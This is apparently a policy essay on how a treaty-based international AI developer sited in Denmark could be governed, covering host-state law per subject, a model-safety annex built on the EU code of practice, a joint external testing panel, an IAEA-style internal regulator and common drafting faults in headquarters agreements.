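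A European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC) is a legal form the EU created in 2009 for shared scientific facilities. The Commission sets up each ERIC by decision, at the request of the states that want to join. EU law governs the ERIC first, then the law of the country where it has its seat, then its own statutes. It is exempt from value-added tax and can write its own purchasing rules, but it has no immunity from national courts.

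An ERIC suits a research laboratory better than a developer that sells access to its models. An ERIC's main task must be non-economic, and it may do only limited commercial work closely related to that task. Companies cannot be members. EU member states and countries associated with the EU's research programs must together hold a majority of the votes, so other countries could join but could not hold an equal share of control.

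Founders can also divide the project. A company under national law could own the land, buildings and power supply, while a small treaty organization rented the computers and trained the models. The EU already favors commercial operators for its planned AI Gigafactories, computing sites that will each cost at least €4–5 billion. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Dividing the project would leave most building, environmental and labor questions to ordinary law. But the model weights would be on the company's premises, so the treaty would have to protect the organization's data wherever it is stored.

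### One site, subject by subject

Suppose the founders still want a treaty organization and put it in Denmark. The site has a one-gigawatt data center, 2,000 staff and 5,000 contractors' workers. The EU is a party to the treaty, so the treaty can validly settle how the AI Act applies. The founders can then choose one of the four techniques for each subject:

| Subject | Technique | Who checks | Reason |
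|---|---|---|---|
| Building and fire safety | The treaty applies Danish law | The municipality and the fire service | The municipality can refuse a permit before construction starts |
| Environment | The treaty applies Danish and EU law | Danish environmental authorities | Noise, exhaust and waste water affect the neighbors |
| Workplace safety | The treaty applies Danish law to everyone on site | The Danish Working Environment Authority | Five out of seven workers come under Danish law anyway |
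| Employment of staff | Internal rules replace Danish law | The ILO tribunal, with arbitration for people who cannot use it | No single member should control the staff's terms |
| Employment of contractors' workers | Danish law, with no special regime | Danish authorities and courts | Their employers have no immunity |
| Personal data | Internal rules that the Commission recognizes in an adequacy decision | An independent board, with periodic reviews by the Commission | European hospitals can send data while the files remain inviolable |
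| Models supplied to others | The treaty applies the AI Act | The Commission's AI Office | Competing companies have the same duties |
| Models used only on site | Internal rules that outside experts recognize as equivalent | An internal regulator and an outside panel | The AI Act's coverage of internal use is disputed |

The physical risks are a good reason to accept host law. At full load for a year, the site would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity, nearly seven times as much as CERN used in 2024. Storing enough diesel to run its backup generators for one day at full load would mean keeping about 5,000 tonnes on site, twice the 2,500 tonnes at which EU rules on major industrial accidents start to apply. Danish officials already know how to inspect a fuel depot, and the developer would gain nothing by writing its own rules for one.

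Inspections raise a security concern, because a fire inspector in a server hall could photograph equipment or plug in a device. Checking sprinklers does not require a login or a phone, so the agreement could provide for a small group of inspectors whom Denmark has cleared in advance, who leave their electronics at the gate and walk with an escort. As at ITER, the two sides could agree on a minimum and maximum number of visits a year, some of them unannounced. An escort must be available at all hours, or the developer could delay every unannounced visit by saying that nobody was free.

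### A standard for model safety

The treaty could apply the AI Act to every model, including those that never leave the site. That would be clear, but the Act deals mainly with products that companies put on a market. A model that only the developer's researchers use, perhaps to design its successor, can be dangerous before it is offered for sale. ITER had a similar problem with pressure rules that suited fission plants. Equivalence would work better for these internal models if the founders can find a standard to compare with and someone competent to make the comparison.

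The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is the best available starting point. The Commission published it in July 2025, and providers can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most advanced models agree to write a safety framework, test for serious risks, report to the AI Office and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. Petropoulos and colleagues already wanted their institution to follow the code when it was still a draft.

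The code is much less exact than the radiation limits at CERN, where an authority can compare one 20-millisievert limit with another. Developers define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable, although they must justify their choices. One developer might stop when a model could help a beginner make a known biological weapon, while another might continue until the model could help an expert design a new one. An outside checker could confirm that both had set a limit and followed it, but could not use the code to decide which limit was right.

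The code's security standard may also be too low. Developers must protect their models against certain attackers, including criminals and disloyal employees, but they choose which others to prepare for. Several governments would have a reason to steal the weights of a model that their rivals had built together, so the founders should require protection against attacks by states.

They can turn the code into a usable standard by adding an annex with figures and dates. The annex could name the tests that each model must take, the results that would stop the work, and how long outside experts have to examine the model. The training threshold needs particular care because a run could pass it quickly. If the site's gigawatt supplied 500,000 chips, at 2 kilowatts each including cooling, and each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, one run would pass the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations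 in about 14 hours. It would pass the American threshold of 10^26 in under six days. Experts would therefore have to review the plan before the run starts.

Figures like these go out of date quickly. The members should be able to change the annex by a vote, without a new treaty, as CERN and its host states can with their list of radiation standards. To stop members from relaxing a limit just before a model breaches it, any weaker limit could take effect only six months after the vote.

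Governments have not agreed on a common standard. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the Commission, called for coordinated standards and mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body to set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. If such a body is created, the developer's treaty could let it take over the outside checks.

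### Who could check the models

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers, and the treaty could give it the right to enter premises when it supervises models, which it otherwise lacks. Its expertise is less certain. Petropoulos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that the Office had struggled to attract leading technical staff, whereas Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had quickly overcome bureaucratic obstacles. That judgment is almost two years old, and the Office has since taken on enforcement. Non-European members might object if an EU authority alone could stop a project they were paying for.

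National AI security institutes have tested advanced models before release, mostly by agreement with the companies. The institutes have relevant skills, but such agreements do not let them order a developer to stop. Each institute also belongs to one government, so if the British institute tested an unreleased model, Britain would learn what the model could do before the other members did.

A joint panel would deal with much of this. The AI Office could work with institutes from two member countries, at least one of them outside the EU, and the institutes could rotate every few years. Their experts would test the model on the developer's own computers, so no copy would leave the site. All members would receive the results at the same time. The treaty should also include a procedure for disagreements within the panel. For example, the strictest opinion could apply for 60 days while an arbitrator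 decides.

The existing proposals rely much more on the members to check themselves. In the plan by Petropoulos and colleagues, a board of government representatives controls the institution without formal external oversight. This board also appoints the members of the expert board that audits the safety framework. In Forethought's draft, the policy on when to train more powerful models can be adopted with two-thirds of the votes, and the United States starts with 52% of them. At ITER in 2022, by contrast, an authority outside the members' control refused to approve assembly.

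### An internal regulator

An organization can also have its own regulator. The IAEA, the UN-linked nuclear agency, uses radiation in its laboratories in Vienna, Seibersdorf and Monaco. It must apply its own safety standards there, according to the foreword to its *Organization, management and staffing of the regulatory body for safety* (2018). An independent regulator on the IAEA's staff oversees the laboratories and the radiation work that the agency organizes or contracts out in member states.

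The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, asked for an outside review of this system, which was the first review of its kind. Ten senior regulators from ten countries and two IAEA staff members spent ten days on it, with an observer from Austria, the host state. The team watched inspections at a laboratory in Seibersdorf and found the system well established, according to the IAEA. The team's leader called the review a model that other organizations could copy.

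The team's recommendations are more useful to a drafter than its praise. The team asked the IAEA to review whether the regulator had enough staff and money, and to consider formal arrangements to protect its independence. The regulator still had to develop an inspection program and formally adopt procedures for authorizing work. The team also suggested that the IAEA consider rating events at its laboratories on the international nuclear event scale. If the world's main nuclear safety agency had left this work unfinished, a new AI developer in a hurry would probably do worse unless its treaty required it to do the work.

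An internal regulator has advantages for AI because the regulator would already have security clearance, could see every training run and would not need consent to enter. But the regulator would have to refuse requests from colleagues, and perhaps from the person who decides the regulator's next contract. The developer's Council should therefore appoint the regulator for one long term and give the regulator a separate budget. Outside reviews should take place every three years, whether or not the Director-General wants them.

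The regulator and the outside panel could divide the work on a model for internal use as follows:

1. Before a training run above the threshold, the researchers submit their plan, their tests and the results at which they would stop.
2. The regulator approves the plan, refuses it or sets conditions, and sends the file to the panel.
3. The panel has 30 days to object. If it does, training cannot start until the researchers have answered the objection to its satisfaction or won in arbitration.
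4. The researchers submit a new file, with test results, before staff use the finished model in their own work.
5. If the developer later wants to supply the model to others, the AI Act applies and the AI Office takes over.

The annex must define each of these stages. ITER was able to lower modules into its assembly pit before it had permission for "assembly". An AI developer could similarly describe months of further training as "testing", or let 500 engineers use a model as part of an "evaluation". Limits on the number of users and on additional computing power would prevent most such arguments.

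### Drafting faults and how they show

Some mistakes in a headquarters agreement go unnoticed for years because the organization and the host are on good terms and nobody reads the text closely. Five of these mistakes are particularly likely at a site like the Danish one.

If the agreement has no access clause for inspectors, the organization's lawyers can question an inspector's right to enter. New York had this problem with fire safety at the UN. A general promise to "cooperate" is not enough. The agreement should name the authorities, the areas they may enter and the notice they must give, and state that their visits waive no immunity.

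The clauses may not say which law applies where the organization has no rule of its own. One sign of this fault is that the organization's own documents give different accounts of which law applies, as CERN's do on environmental rules. The fault becomes expensive when an accident leads to arbitration. The founders could write: "Where the organization has no rule of its own on safety, health or the environment, the law of the host state applies." This clause should exclude staff employment, or Danish labor law might fill every gap in the staff rules.

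**If the agreement has no procedure for changes in host law**, either the site keeps following a standard that Denmark has replaced, or a new requirement takes effect at once and the members argue over who should pay. The agreement should require Denmark to give notice of relevant changes and give the developer a fixed time to adapt. It could also make Denmark pay for any requirement that applies only to the developer. France accepted a narrower version of this for ITER's dismantling fund. If an internal rule depends on equivalence with an outside standard, a change in that standard should lead to a new review.

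**Without a suspension power,** host-state authorities can only ask the organization to stop in an emergency, as at CERN. For an AI developer, the agreement also has to define what a suspension order stops. An order could pause a training run, end internal use of a model or cut off outside users. Deleting the weights should need the Council's consent because, unlike these measures, it cannot be undone.

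Suspensions would be expensive. Petropoulos and colleagues budget about €25 billion for data centers and give AI chips an average life of four years. If the whole sum were spent on chips, each idle day would waste about €17 million. The regulator and the panel should be able to order a suspension at once, but because of this cost, an arbitrator should review it within ten days. The suspension should stay in force during the review, because otherwise the developer could keep using a dangerous model by appealing.

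When an international organization has no independent complaint body, people with nowhere else to go sue it, and it pleads immunity each time. A developer that offers them no reasonable alternative to court risks losing its immunity. The ILO tribunal would cover its staff, but not a rejected job applicant, a neighbor kept awake by cooling fans, or someone whose medical records appear in a model's answers. The treaty should let all of them complain to an independent body whose members the Council appoints for a single term. The body needs the power to see the files, order a correction and award compensation. For harm that a model causes far from the site, the developer could accept arbitration and carry insurance, so that a successful claimant does not depend on its willingness to pay.
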